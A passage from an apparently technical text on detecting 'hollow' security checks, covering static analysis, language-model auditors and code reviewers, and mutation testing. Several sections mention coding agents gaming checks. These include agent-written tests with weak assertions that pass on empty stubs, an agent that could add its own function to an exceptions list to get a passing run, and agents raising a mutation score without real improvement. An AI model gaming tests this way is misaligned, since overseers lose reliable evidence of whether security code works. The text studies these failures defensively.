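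A patch by DeepSeek-V4 Pro for OpenEMR failed in a different way. It correctly added a permission check to a page of patient reports, but it didn't take that permission away from front-office and accounting staff, which the repair also required. As a result, the check refused people without the permission but let through the two groups it was supposed to stop.

The model probably made the XWiki mistake because, in that condition, it saw only the files that the official patch had changed, and `active` was defined in another file. When the researchers let models request any file in the project, the share of attempts that blocked the attack rose from 57% to 72% on average, while the share that passed the functional tests hardly changed. The overall success rate improved for all eight models except Kimi K2.7-Code. These results support the suspicion that missing information leads models to write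 checks that don't work, though they cover failed repairs in general.

Human developers also made similar mistakes. Three of the 46 official patches failed to stop the attack, and two more stopped it but refused legitimate users. The other 41, or 89%, passed both tests. Claude Code, the best of the AI systems, averaged 79%.

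## Finding hollow checks by analysing the source code

Static analysis examines a program without running it. The lint rules for tests are a simple kind, each looking for one suspicious pattern. Hollow checks take too many forms to list as patterns, but a few questions about how a function works cover most of them. To answer these questions, an analyser parses the source into a syntax tree, which records how statements and expressions nest, and works out the order in which statements can run. It can then follow every path through a function, including paths no test has taken.

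### Questions to ask about the token verifier

The analyser first has to find the checks. Names are the easiest clue, because words such as `verify`, `can` and `is_safe` suggest that a function makes a decision. The return type also helps, since a check usually returns true or false, or returns nothing and raises an error to refuse. The most reliable clue is where the function is used. If its result determines whether `payroll_records` runs, the function is a check, even if its name is `prepare_request`. To use this clue, somebody must first list the actions that need protection.

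The next question is whether the check can refuse at all. The analyser looks for refusal sites, counting any returned expression that might be false as one. It also has to establish that the program can reach them:

```python
    if True or token is None:
        return True
    return False
```

The last line never runs. An analyser that evaluates constant conditions will detect this, but it may miss the problem when the condition is less obvious. No method can decide for every program whether a given condition can ever hold, so practical tools approximate.

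If a check can refuse, its refusal should depend on its input. A value has a data dependence on another if the program uses the second to compute the first, directly or through intermediate steps. In the working verifier, `claims` has a data dependence on `token` because `parse` computes `claims` from `token`. But the verifier returns only the constants `True` and `False`, which have no data dependence on the token. The token affects which `return` statement runs, which is called control dependence, so the analyser has to trace both kinds. The refusal for a malformed token depends on `token` alone. The other three refusals also depend on `public_key`, `now` and `audience` respectively, so every parameter can affect the verdict.

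The result also depends on how far the analyser follows function calls. The faulty `signature_matches` that compares a signature with itself never uses its `public_key` parameter. An analyser will detect this if it follows the call from `verify_token` into this helper, but it may miss the fault if it stops at the call and treats every argument as used.

The analyser must also follow each error handler, and each branch for missing data, to see whether it makes the check pass. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) describes a modest tool of this kind for agents that write scripts for chip-design software. Before an agent submits a script, the tool searches the script's syntax tree for four documented mistakes, including error handlers that silently ignore the error. It flagged none of 158 reference solutions, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out false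 alarms on other code.

Finally, the analyser has to examine the code outside the check to determine whether the program calls the check before the protected action and whether a refusal stops that action. Apache Accumulo's `canFlush` would have passed all the earlier tests, because the fault was in the code that ignored its result.

### The procedure, traced on three hollow verifiers

Put together, the questions form this procedure:

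```text
checks = functions selected by name, type or position

for each check:
    1. find the refusal sites that some path can reach
       if there are none, report "cannot refuse"
    2. for each input the check should examine:
       if no reachable refusal depends on it, report "ignores this input"
    3. for each path that ends in acceptance:
       if it passes through an error handler, or skips a comparison
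       that another accepting path makes, report "may fail open"

for each path from an incoming request to a protected action:
    4. if the path calls no check, report "unguarded"
    5. if the action can run after a refusal, report "answer not used"
```

Step 3 catches the verifier that skips the signature comparison when the signature is empty, because only one of its two accepting paths calls `signature_matches`.

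Now take three hollow verifiers. One logs a signature mismatch and then returns `True` anyway. Another decodes the token and returns `claims is not None`. The last is a variation on the verifier that trusts a key from the token's own header:

```python
def verify_token(token, public_key, now, audience):
    claims = parse(token)
    if claims is None:
        return False
    key = header(token).get("key", public_key)
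    if not signature_matches(token, key):
        return False
    if now >= claims["exp"]:
        return False
    if claims["aud"] != audience:
        return False
    return True
```

The `get` call takes the key from the token's header if there is one and otherwise uses the service's own key.

| Step | Logs the mismatch | Only decodes | Takes the key from the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can it refuse? | No, reported | Yes, if decoding fails | Yes, at four sites |
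| 2. Which inputs matter? | None, reported | Only `token`; the other three reported | All four |
| 3. Do accepting paths skip anything? | No | No | No |
| 4 and 5. Does the service call it and obey? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Caught | Caught | Escapes |

The procedure misses the last verifier, whose verdict does depend on `public_key`, but only for tokens that don't include their own key. It traces where values come from but doesn't identify which of them the sender controls.

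Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the same fault in their software for running agents, where a check examined a value chosen by the party being checked. One object was an empty string that reported itself as non-empty. Requiring the object to exist wouldn't have helped, because it did exist. Their advice is "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself". For tokens, an analyser can enforce this with taint tracking, which marks all data from the sender and follows it through the program. A rule can then forbid using marked data as the verification key. Somebody has to write that rule, though, and it doesn't cover other values the sender should not choose.

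The analyser would also miss Kimi's patch for XWiki, because the patch's condition reads a property of the user's account. The analyser would need XWiki's data definitions to detect that the property doesn't exist.

### Constant functions that belong in the program

Some functions accept everything on purpose, such as the openly marked stub in at_jet. If an analyser reports them all, most developers will soon stop reading its reports. The analyser can recognise a word such as "placeholder" and lower the urgency of its report. A sensible rule would allow the stub during development but fail the production build if the stub is still there.

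Default methods are harder to judge:

```python
class Page:
    def may_view(self, user):
        return True       # public unless a page overrides this

class PayrollPage(Page):
    def may_view(self, user):
        return user.role == "director"
```

The default `may_view` returns `True`, which is correct for the home page, and `PayrollPage` overrides it with a real check. But if someone adds a `BonusPage` and forgets `may_view` or misspells it, the page inherits the default and everyone can read it. The analyser should flag `BonusPage`, and to do that it must work out which version of `may_view` runs for each page.

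Test-only switches cause a similar problem. If the verifier starts with `if settings.TESTING: return True`, step 3 reports it because this accepting path skips all the comparisons. The switch is harmless if production never turns it on, but the analyser can't tell that from the source alone, so it also needs the production settings. Moving the switch into the test code is better because it leaves nothing to report or misconfigure.

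Unused inputs can also be legitimate. A framework may require every check to accept the same four parameters, so a check that doesn't need the time must still accept it. Projects usually keep a list of accepted exceptions for such cases. An agent that edits tests to get a passing run could also add its own function to that list, so a person should approve each entry.

### How well nine detectors found planted faults

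Research on the misuse of cryptography, a neighbouring field, offers good evidence about analysers. In *Why Crypto-detectors Fail*, Ami, Cooper and colleagues (2021) built MASC to test programs that search Java and Android code for such misuse. They collected 105 kinds of misuse from 40 academic and industrial sources and selected 19. MASC wrote each of the 19 in many ways and inserted the resulting 20,303 faulty variants into 13 Android apps and four parts of a messaging server. Nearly all of the variants compiled.

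The researchers ran nine detectors on the altered programs and compared the reports with those for the originals. On average, 7,540 variants went undetected. MASC inserted the same misuse in many places, so this figure isn't a miss rate for ordinary code. The researchers examined 350 undetected variants by hand to find the causes and identified 19 distinct flaws. They counted a flaw only if the detector should have caught that kind of misuse according to its documentation.

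Some of the detectors' flaws were trivial. DES is an old, insecure encryption algorithm, and Java accepts its name in capitals or lower case. CryptoGuard reported `"DES"` but missed `"des"` until its developers accepted a patch from the researchers. QARK missed both. Another detector, which the researchers did not name, missed DES when the program stored `"DES"` in a variable before using it.

Other variants were hollow checks. MASC generated certificate checks that never raised an error, host-name checks that always returned true, and loops that appeared to examine something but had no effect on the result. It also put refusals behind conditions that could never be true, much like the `if True or ...` above. Eight of the nine detectors were meant to find faulty certificate checks. Four of them missed a refusal behind an obviously impossible condition, and seven missed one whose condition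 included realistic details such as the number of certificates. Two of the detectors, LGTM and GitHub Code Security, missed even the plainest version.

The researchers found exactly this disguise in a Stack Overflow post, among a developer's attempts to get Google Play, Android's app store, to accept a faulty certificate check. People were writing code to satisfy automatic checkers well before coding agents did.

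A detector can also pass code that it hasn't checked. CryptoGuard skipped every class whose package name contained "android." or ended in "android", which excluded much of the LinkedIn and LastPass apps. It also read only part of most large Android apps. A clean report was no evidence that the skipped code was sound, so anyone using an analyser should plant a fault in the files they want checked and confirm that the analyser reports it.

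Detector developers disagreed about what their tools should catch. Xanitizer's designers aimed for anything an analyser could compute, however rare. The LGTM and GitHub Code Security team wanted evidence that a pattern was frequent in real programs before changing anything. Requiring that evidence keeps false alarms down, but by design it can leave unusual hollow checks unreported.

Newer work has widened the testing, but the problem remains. *Beyond Static Tools* (2024) still described existing tools as prone to false alarms and poor at detecting altered forms of known misuse. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) reviews similar comparisons for Python and adds one on real Go programs. None of these studies measures hollow checks as a separate class.

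### Language models that infer what a check should do

Static analysis works well for cryptography because the rules are the same in every program. DES, for example, is always insecure. Authorization rules, however, depend on the program. Code that returns a record to any employee who requests it is correct for a shared holiday calendar but a serious flaw for payslips. Widely used analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep therefore mostly test whether a familiar authorization check is present, so they accept a check with the right name even if it never denies access.

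Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, use language models to recover the missing rule from the program itself. Their system works in stages:

1. An agent identifies the program's framework, database and login libraries, and how it decides who may see which records.
2. Two agents write search patterns for the program's routes, which are the addresses and operations it responds to, and for the guards and database queries behind them. A conventional program applies the patterns and builds a map.
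3. For each route, an agent reads the code and lists the properties the route should guarantee. It then locates the code that enforces each property and tries to describe a request that the program would accept although the property forbids it.
4. If it can describe such a request, it reports the route.

For the payroll service, a property might be that only the director and the employee concerned may read a payslip. If the guard always returns `True`, the agent can describe a request that violates this property, such as employee 12 requesting payslip 17.

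The researchers tested ABSENTIA on 30 published authorization flaws in 25 open-source web applications. They compared it with two analysers and a plain agent that used the same model as ABSENTIA but chose for itself what to read. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked a sample of reports against the code.

| Method | Flaws found, of 30 | Average reports per case | Reports the model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
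| CodeQL | 0 | not given | not given |
| Semgrep | 0 | 213 | not given |
| Plain agent | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route, without the list of properties | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| ABSENTIA | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

Most of the improvement came from reading every route. The plain agent could take 200 steps but used 59 on average, usually because it decided it had finished. Listing the properties first hardly changed the number of flaws found, but it cut the number of reports by a third.

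ABSENTIA still reported two of the 19 flaws after the developers had fixed them, so 17 is the safer count. False alarms are a bigger problem. A security researcher who checked a sample without seeing the model's answers confirmed 42% of ABSENTIA's reports, compared with the model's 50%. Someone auditing a typical case would read 77 reports, and half or more of them might be wrong. Duarte and colleagues couldn't calculate a conventional false-positive rate because nobody knows every flaw in these applications. On artificial injection tests with known safe cases, ABSENTIA flagged 42% of the safe cases in Python and 62% in Java. Using Claude Sonnet 5 reduced the Python figure to 14%, at about six times the cost.

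Of the 11 flaws ABSENTIA missed, three were in routes that weren't on its map. For the other eight, an agent read the right route but didn't recognise the problem. A full run cost a median of $44, so a project might reserve it for occasional audits and use cheaper analysers on every change.

A model that is given an analyser's notes may repeat their claims without checking them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines how far models defer to such notes. One safeguard it tests is an instruction to quote the code behind each note and ignore any note that the code doesn't support.

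### Agents that review changes before merging

Reviewing a single change takes less reading than auditing a whole application. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of review with SecPRBench, a set of 265 code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities or failed to remove them. The changes came from nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each agent received the change, its description and the rest of the code, but no hint about the flaw. It got credit only if it explained the actual cause of the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the models tested, judged the explanations.

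The eight models found between 32.5% (MiniMax M3) and 78.1% (Grok 4.6) of the flaws. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three-quarters, and the differences among the top four were too small to be meaningful. On average, the agents found nearly three in four memory errors but only about half of the logic errors, the group closest to hollow checks. The projects are written in C, C++ and Rust, so results may differ for web logins.

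In 68% of misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it incorrectly. Scoring by location alone would count many of these as successes. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), for example, credited conventional analysers with a detection for almost any finding within three lines of a planted defect.

The study doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The agents also reviewed a repaired version of each change, and the judge never credited them with finding the removed flaw there. But Yang and colleagues explain that a report the judge rejected might still have wrongly claimed the flaw was present, and that other findings could be right or wrong.

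Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, measured how often their reviewer, PRGuard, blocked properly repaired changes. PRGuard collects related code, proposes a vulnerability, and then checks in a separate step whether the code supports it. With GPT-5.5, it blocked 5 of 50 repaired changes and 43 of 63 vulnerable ones. With DeepSeek v4-pro, it blocked 4 repaired changes and 49 vulnerable ones. A few of the blocks on vulnerable changes were for the wrong reason.

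Review tools are especially likely to block a change for the wrong reason when a guard is missing. Of 14 such changes, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked nine but named the real flaw in only three. PRGuard with DeepSeek also blocked nine and named the real flaw in all of them. The comparison is somewhat biased toward PRGuard, because an earlier PRGuard run had discovered some of the vulnerabilities in the wider test set. CodeQL found none of the intended flaws in the 21 changes to which its rules applied.

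A reviewer who correctly blocks a change but gives the wrong reason can leave a hollow check in place. If the reviewer blocks the payroll change because of a badly formatted log message, the programmer will fix the message and resubmit the change with `return True` untouched. CodeRabbit found none of the seven flaws whose evidence was outside the changed files, where a check's caller or data definitions often are.

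### The dispute over human reviewers

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. According to the paper, people tend to approve agent-written code because it looks correct and its tests pass, and they can't keep up with the volume. Agents can read the surrounding code and run the tests on every change, without making anyone wait a day for an answer.

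Some evidence supports him. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of Copilot's. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the change, but these figures make it hard to treat human review as a dependable safeguard. SecPRBench supports him more strongly. Its projects had already merged all 265 changes, presumably after human review in most cases, and the best agents would have caught about three-quarters of the flaws. This shows that agents can add a great deal to existing review, but not that they can replace it, because the set contains none of the flaws that human reviewers had caught.

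Monperrus acknowledges that a model may silently approve a change it doesn't understand, and may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code. He proposes requiring agreement among several independent agents and training them to admit uncertainty. Several agents do find more flaws together, but the gain is limited because their mistakes overlap. All eight models in SecPRBench missed the same 23 flaws, far more than if their mistakes were independent. Agents' reviews can also vary between runs, although Monperrus claims they are deterministic. When Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of eight smaller cases, it found two of the flaws in some runs but not in others.

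For hollow checks, the disagreement is narrower than the title of Monperrus's paper suggests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for code where a named person is legally accountable, and a change to `verify_token` surely falls into one of those categories. A person can also say what the check is supposed to protect, which an agent can only infer. If nothing in the payroll code indicates that payslips are private, an agent reading it has little reason to report a guard that lets everyone see them.

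## Deleting the check to see whether any test notices

An analyser or a reviewer has to work out from the source code whether a check can ever reject anything. Another approach is to break the check on purpose and run the tests. If the payroll project's tests still pass after someone deletes the signature comparison, they would also pass if a coding agent had left it out.

Deleting a check to see whether a test fails is a form of mutation testing, an idea from the 1970s. A tool makes one small change to a program and runs the tests on the changed version, called a mutant. The mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. In `verify_token`, for example, a tool might change `now >= claims["exp"]` to `now > claims["exp"]`. This mutant accepts a token at the exact moment it expires, so only a test that checks a token at that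 moment can kill it.

Most small changes like this have little to do with checks that always pass. Deleting the code that makes a check reject something, or the check's entire body, is a more direct experiment.

### Emptying a whole function

Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, introduced the version that removes everything, now known as extreme mutation testing. It works on methods, which are functions that belong to a class:

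1. Add logging statements to the program.
2. Run all the tests once and use the log to record which methods each test runs. Leave out any test that already fails.
3. Choose a method and delete its whole body. If it has to return a value, make it return a constant.
4. Run the tests that cover this method and record whether any fail. Then restore the method and move on to the next.

A method that returns a number or a piece of text gets two mutants that return different constants, such as 0 and 1, because a single constant might match what the tests expect. A true-or-false method gets one mutant that returns `true` and one that returns `false`. If the tests run a method but none fails on any of its mutants, the method is pseudo-tested.

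The paper's example is a small class that adds numbers and reports whether the total is even. Its only test, which gives the class 100% coverage, adds 6 to a total of 0 and asserts that the result is even. Deleting the body of `add` leaves the total at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes.

For the payroll verifier, with `test_valid_token` as the only test, the procedure gives this result:

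| New body of `verify_token` | Result for the valid token | `test_valid_token` |
|---|---|---|
| `return False` | `False` | fails |
| `return True` | `True` | passes |

Under the original rule, killing one of the two mutants is enough, so `verify_token` counts as tested even though its only test passes on the gutted verifier. The rule makes sense for most functions, where neither constant is more dangerous than the other. In a login check, `return True` is more dangerous because it lets everyone in, while `return False` locks everyone out. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (Betka and Wagner, 2021) calls a method partially tested when only one of its two mutants survives. A search for unprotected checks needs to include these methods and identify which mutant survived.

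Checks that refuse by raising an error avoid this problem. They return nothing, so their only mutant has an empty body and accepts everything. If a project tested the earlier `require_valid` function only with a valid token, the function would be pseudo-tested.

### What a surviving mutant proves

If the `return True` mutant survives, the tests can't distinguish the existing check from one that accepts everything. The existing check may still work. The working payroll verifier rejects every bad token, but the mutant survives because no test sends one.

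A killed mutant provides more information about the check itself. If a test with a forged token passes on the original check and fails when the check is replaced with `return True`, the original must have done something different in that test, most likely refusing the token. The check is therefore not hollow for that token, though it may be hollow on another path.

Extreme mutation tools also skip the most obvious hollow checks. Niedermayr and colleagues leave out methods that are already empty, because emptying them again changes nothing. The Descartes tool, which Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) built for *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, also leaves out methods that return a constant, so a verifier consisting only of `return True` would never appear in its report. Static analysis finds such methods easily, so it makes sense to use both.

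### Pseudo-tested methods in real projects

In the 14 Java projects that Niedermayr and colleagues examined, the share of pseudo-tested methods depended on the kind of test. It averaged 11% in the six projects with unit tests, which exercise one small part of a program, and 35% in the eight with system tests, which run the whole program. System tests run many methods but often check only the final output, so a method can stop working without any test failing.

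Later studies found similar shares. Betka and Wagner cite a median of 10.1% across 19 open-source projects. In their own study of industrial software for testing semiconductors, 291 of 2,041 methods (14%) were pseudo-tested. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found pseudo-tested methods in all 21 of their Java projects, from 1% to 46% of the methods in each. Overall, the tests would have missed the removal of 2,540 of 28,808 methods (9%).

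These studies predate coding agents and cover methods of every kind, so they don't show how many security checks could be deleted without any test failing. The share could be higher for checks than for methods overall, because the studies count a true-or-false check as tested even if all its tests use valid input.

One of the pseudo-tested methods was in AuthzForce, an engine for authorization decisions:

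```java
protected void checkNumberOfArgs(int numInputs) {
    if (numInputs < 2)
        throw new IllegalArgumentException();
}
```

Six tests ran this check, but they all supplied enough arguments, so none failed when the check's body was deleted. Ordinary mutation testing made the check look better tested than it was. The tests killed two of five small mutants, but only because those two raised an error on valid input, not because any test detected that the check had become too permissive.

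In Apache Commons Collections, a library of data structures, the fault was in the test. Some lists don't support adding items and should raise an error when a program tries to add one. The test called `add` and discarded any error, so it still passed when `add` was emptied and no longer raised one. Vera-Pérez and colleagues added a line after the call to make the test fail if `add` raised no error, and the project accepted the change.

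The lead developers of three projects reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods and considered only 30 worth more testing. They dismissed many of the others as trivial, rarely used or only there for debugging. Niedermayr and colleagues rated validation methods as low severity because they usually have little influence on how a program runs. The AuthzForce developers disagreed and wanted checks like `checkNumberOfArgs` tested as precisely as possible. Their view fits security checks better, because a login check matters only when somebody sends a bad token.

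### Tests by coding agents that passed on an empty function

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) used extreme mutation to grade tests written by coding agents. Their benchmark, *SWE Atlas*, has 90 test-writing tasks based on real open-source projects. The agent receives a description of the behaviour to test, finds the relevant code and writes the tests. The researchers first run the tests on the working program, where they should pass. They then replace the code under test with a stub that does nothing and rerun the tests, which should now fail.

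In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote tests for `handle_mail_rule`, a function in the document archive paperless-ngx that applies a user's rule to an email inbox. It chose to test an inbox in which every message was already marked as read. The tests asserted that the function returned 0, that a call counter stayed at 0 and that the inbox still held two messages. The stub, which replaced the function's whole body with `return 0`, also satisfied all three assertions, so the tests passed.

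GPT-5.4 had picked a situation where the correct behaviour is to do nothing, so a stub passes too. Using a valid token in the payroll project has the same weakness. The reference tests for the mail task instead used rules that mark messages as read, delete them or move them to another folder, all of which require the function to change the inbox, so a stub fails.

This was part of a pattern among the tests that failed the second run. Agents often wrote many tests with weak assertions. These tests mostly covered what a function should do when everything goes well and rarely checked what it should not do.

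GPT-5.4 completed 44% of the test-writing tasks with OpenAI's agent software, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 39% with Anthropic's. These figures understate how often the tests caught the stub, because the agents also had to cover a list of required behaviours and describe their tests accurately. More submissions passed the stub test than covered the required behaviours. Newer models have been released since, and successive versions of Claude Opus had been improving on a subset of the tasks. But an empty function is easy to catch, and tests that detect one may still miss the removal of a single check that rejects bad input.

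### Deleting one refusal at a time

The payroll verifier has four refusal sites. To find out which ones the tests protect, somebody can replace each `return False` in turn with `pass`, which does nothing in Python:

```python
    if now >= claims["exp"]:
        pass              # was: return False
```

After each deletion, the tests run and the refusal goes back in. The score is the number of deletions that make a test fail, divided by the number of refusals. It depends on which tokens the tests contain:

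| Deleted refusal | Valid token only | Valid token, random letters, forged token | Valid token and four bad ones with one defect each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed token | survives | survives | killed |
| Wrong signature | survives | killed | killed |
| Expired token | survives | survives | killed |
| Wrong audience | survives | survives | killed |
| **Score** | **0 of 4** | **1 of 4** | **4 of 4** |

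The tests in the middle column protect only one refusal, although they look reasonable and would satisfy extreme mutation, since the valid token catches `return False` and the forged token catches `return True`. Deleting the first refusal, which rejects malformed tokens, doesn't make the random-letters test fail. Random letters also lack a valid signature, so they fail the signature comparison instead and the test still gets the `False` it expects.

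To detect that the first refusal has been deleted, a test needs a correctly signed token without an expiry time, for which the verifier's `parse` function returns `None`. Without the refusal, this token passes the signature comparison, and the program then crashes when it looks up the expiry time in `None`. The crash makes the test fail, which counts as a kill even though the verifier did not accept the token. If any of the other three refusals is deleted, the verifier accepts a token whose only defect is the one that refusal checked for.

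In *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024) deleted single statements as well as whole methods in 27 Java projects to measure how much extreme mutation misses. They found 722 statements that the tests ran but that could be deleted without making any test fail. Of these, 350 (48%) were in methods that extreme mutation had classed as properly tested. Such statements made up only about 1% of the total, but some of them were refusal sites.

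One example is in Apache Commons Codec, a library that converts data between formats. Its `decode` method should raise an error for badly encoded text. The test supplies such text, and its error handler checks the error's type. When Maton and colleagues deleted the statement that raises the error, the handler never ran, so the test passed without checking anything. The method as a whole counted as tested because other tests used its normal output.

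Ordinary mutation tools may not make up for this. With its default settings, PIT, a widely used tool for Java, produced only 82 mutants for the 1,997 statements that raise errors in these projects. A good mutation score from PIT can therefore be very weak evidence that the tests check whether a program raises errors when it should.

### A verifier with 112 refusals

Hill applied refusal-site deletion to the program he had written to verify bundles of evidence. A bundle contains data files, a hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and headline numbers calculated from the data. The verifier compares the hashes, recalculates the numbers and refuses the bundle if anything doesn't match. Accepted results go into a public registry.

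An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, audited the verifier and got a false bundle past it. The bundle claimed 9,999 verdicts when the data contained three. He replaced one file with the four characters `null` and updated its hash. The recalculation then had no data to work through, so it found no mismatch. Hill accepted D'Erme's repair and searched the repaired verifier by hand, where he found four more forgeries:

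1. The verifier compared only numbers. Writing a headline figure as text, `"9999"` in quotation marks, skipped the comparison.
2. Each bundle lists the checks that apply to its own data. Deleting the check that recalculated a figure left only a loose comparison, which accepted any value that appeared somewhere in the recalculated data.
3. One type of bundle reports a vulnerability score in which serious failures weigh more. The verifier gave unknown severity labels a weight of zero, so changing "critical" to "Critical" and "med" to "Med" on failed cases reduced the score from 0.45 to 0.
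4. The verifier refused wrong identifiers for the code and prompts behind a result, but it skipped the comparison if the identifiers were absent.

The verifier's written specification explicitly let non-numeric values through and gave unknown severities no weight, so a reviewer comparing the code with the specification would have found no disagreement on either point.

Hill then checked how many of the verifier's refusals had ever been tested. He found 112 refusal sites, meaning lines that add a reason to the list of failures, and wrote a script that replaced each with `pass`. He counted a deletion as caught if a unit test failed, the verifier stopped accepting a known good bundle, or it accepted one of 16 bundles he had tampered with for testing.

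| Stage | Refusals | Deletions caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repairing the four forgeries | 112 | 37 | 0.330 |
| After repairing them | 119 | 39 | 0.328 |
| After adding a test for each unprotected refusal | 119 | 112 | 0.941 |
| Later version, with three refusals excluded | 143 | 143 | 1.000 |

At first, two-thirds of the 112 refusals could be deleted without any test failing. The fixes for the forgeries added seven refusals, but the new tampered bundles protected only two of them, and the tests still protected only 37 of the original 112. Fixing the reported faults and adding tests for them, the usual response to an audit, stopped the known forgeries but left the other refusals as unprotected as before.

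Hill next wrote 75 tests, one for each deletion that had survived at the start, and the score rose to 0.941. He acknowledges that much of this rise was inevitable, because he designed each test to fail when a particular refusal was deleted. Writing 75 tests was also far more work than repairing four faults, so the comparison doesn't show which approach achieves more for the same effort. It does show that a list of surviving deletions can direct developers to refusals that an auditor had no reason to examine.

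After the score first properly reached 1.000, support for a new type of bundle added 12 refusals and lowered the score to 0.972. Hill now runs the deletions automatically when the code changes and requires a score of at least 0.99.

### Why 16 tampered bundles could not protect 112 refusals

The 16 tampered bundles were meant to show that the verifier could reject a bad bundle. Without the unit tests, they caught only 10 of the 112 deletions, and even perfect ones could have caught no more than 16. Deleting a check lets a tampered bundle through only if no other check rejects it, so each bundle can expose at most one deletion.

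This limit applies when a test checks only whether the verifier accepted the bundle. Hill's 75 new tests check the exact list of reasons for refusal. If a bundle has two defects, deleting either refusal changes the list, so one test can catch either deletion. The payroll verifier returns only `False`, so its tests need a separate token for each refusal.

### What the score leaves out

Three of the four forgeries worked by bypassing refusals that could be deleted without any test failing, so the measurement pointed to the right parts of the code. The exception, the second forgery, worked because the verifier had no rule requiring at least one check to cover each piece of evidence, and a tool that deletes existing refusals cannot detect a missing one.

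A perfect score has the same limit. D'Erme later reported that the verifier accepted a bundle in which one file was only a link to a file outside the bundle, and Hill reproduced this on the version that had scored 1.000. The score showed that the tests protected the 143 refusals it counted, but the verifier also needed to refuse bundles containing such links.

All these results come from one system. Hill wrote the verifier, the tests, the deletion script and the paper, and every bundle in the registry came from his own projects. D'Erme's audit is the only outside evidence. The study is a detailed example of how refusals can go untested, but its figures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in other software.

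### Measuring tools that passed without measuring

Hill's first measurement of the verifier after the repairs gave a false score of 119 out of 119. Two unit tests were already failing before the script deleted anything, because one of the new checks had correctly rejected two real bundles that those tests expected to pass. The script counted a deletion as caught if any test failed, so it counted all 119.

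The remedy is to run the tests on the undamaged program first and stop if any of them fail. PIT does this by default. Hill added the same rule to his script, and the true score was 39 out of 119.

He records seven cases in which a tool or command reported success without doing its job:

- A script reported that the verifier had refused all 16 tampered bundles, but the verifier had never started. The script counted any error as a refusal.
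- The same script did this again months later because of a wrong module path.
- A script for trying out forgeries failed to edit the bundle because it had the wrong filename. It then reported that the verifier had accepted the forgery, when the bundle was unchanged.
- Hill demonstrated a fifth forgery on an outdated copy of the code. It didn't work on the current one.
- The deletion script produced the false 119 out of 119.
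- A command that should have updated the figures in the paper found no matching text, changed nothing and reported no error.
- An automated job downloaded other projects so that more tests could run, but looked for them in a folder that didn't exist. The tests that needed them were skipped.

Testing a known-good bundle in the same run catches some of these mistakes. If the verifier hasn't started, it can't accept the good bundle either, which shows that its apparent refusals of the bad ones aren't real. This is how Hill noticed the second failure. For the payroll service, a script that tries four bad tokens should also try the valid one.

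Checking only the verdict can also hide why a verifier rejected a bundle. On Windows, a common setting changed the files' line endings when somebody downloaded the project, which altered their hashes. The verifier still rejected all 20 tampered bundles, but for 14 of them it no longer reported the reason the bundle was meant to test. It also rejected the good bundle, which revealed the problem.

### Cost, and deletions that no test can catch

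Each mutant requires another run of the tests that cover it, which is the main computing cost. Betka and Wagner compared three options on the semiconductor software, whose 11,424 tests normally finish in 12 seconds:

| Method | Mutants | Survivors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme mutation | 2,706 | 409 | 13 minutes |
| Ordinary mutation, default changes | 7,989 | 2,176 | 37 minutes |
| Ordinary mutation, all changes | 79,350 | 23,835 | 4 hours 1 minute |

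Examining the survivors can take much longer than producing them. At a hypothetical five minutes each, the 291 pseudo-tested methods would take about 24 hours to examine, and the 2,176 survivors of default mutation would take more than seven days. Deleting only refusals shortens both steps. Hill's script took 5 minutes and 46 seconds for 143 deletions, and the payroll verifier needs only four deletions.

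Two developers whom Betka and Wagner interviewed said they would be most likely to fix a pseudo-tested method while writing its tests. They would probably not fix one they learned about during code review, when they usually have other priorities.

Some survivors have nothing to do with poor tests. An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program for every input, so no test can kill it. Suppose the payroll verifier began like this:

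```python
    if token == "":
        return False
    claims = parse(token)
    if claims is None:
        return False
```

Deleting the first refusal makes no difference, because `parse` can't decode an empty string and the second refusal rejects it. In a report, this equivalent mutant looks like an untested refusal. No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, so somebody has to examine the doubtful ones. Extreme mutation produces fewer equivalent mutants because removing a whole function usually changes what the program does. When Maton and colleagues inspected 119 supposedly unneeded statements by hand, four were equivalent mutants and another 12 did work that nobody would normally test, such as logging.

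Hill handled such cases by removing one refusal that could never run and excluding others from the score. The final version excludes three, which could reject a bundle only if a file became unreadable between two reads. Exclusions are reasonable, but they also make it easy to raise the score, because each excluded survivor reduces the total. His script therefore records how many lines each exclusion should match and stops if that number changes.

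Reorganising the code can also raise the score without changing the program's behaviour or improving the tests. Hill moved four refusals into one shared helper function, and the script then counted them as a single site. Deleting that site disabled all four refusals, so a test for any one of them was enough to catch the deletion. The script now stops unless the number of sites matches a total written down in advance. If a coding agent is asked to raise the score, a person should approve any change to that total.

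## Feeding the check inputs it must refuse

Deleting refusals shows what the tests can detect. The most direct way to find out whether the check itself works is a negative test, which sends the check something it must refuse. For example, anyone who can send a forged token to the payroll service can see at once whether it is accepted, without reading any source code.

### Comparing two acceptance rates

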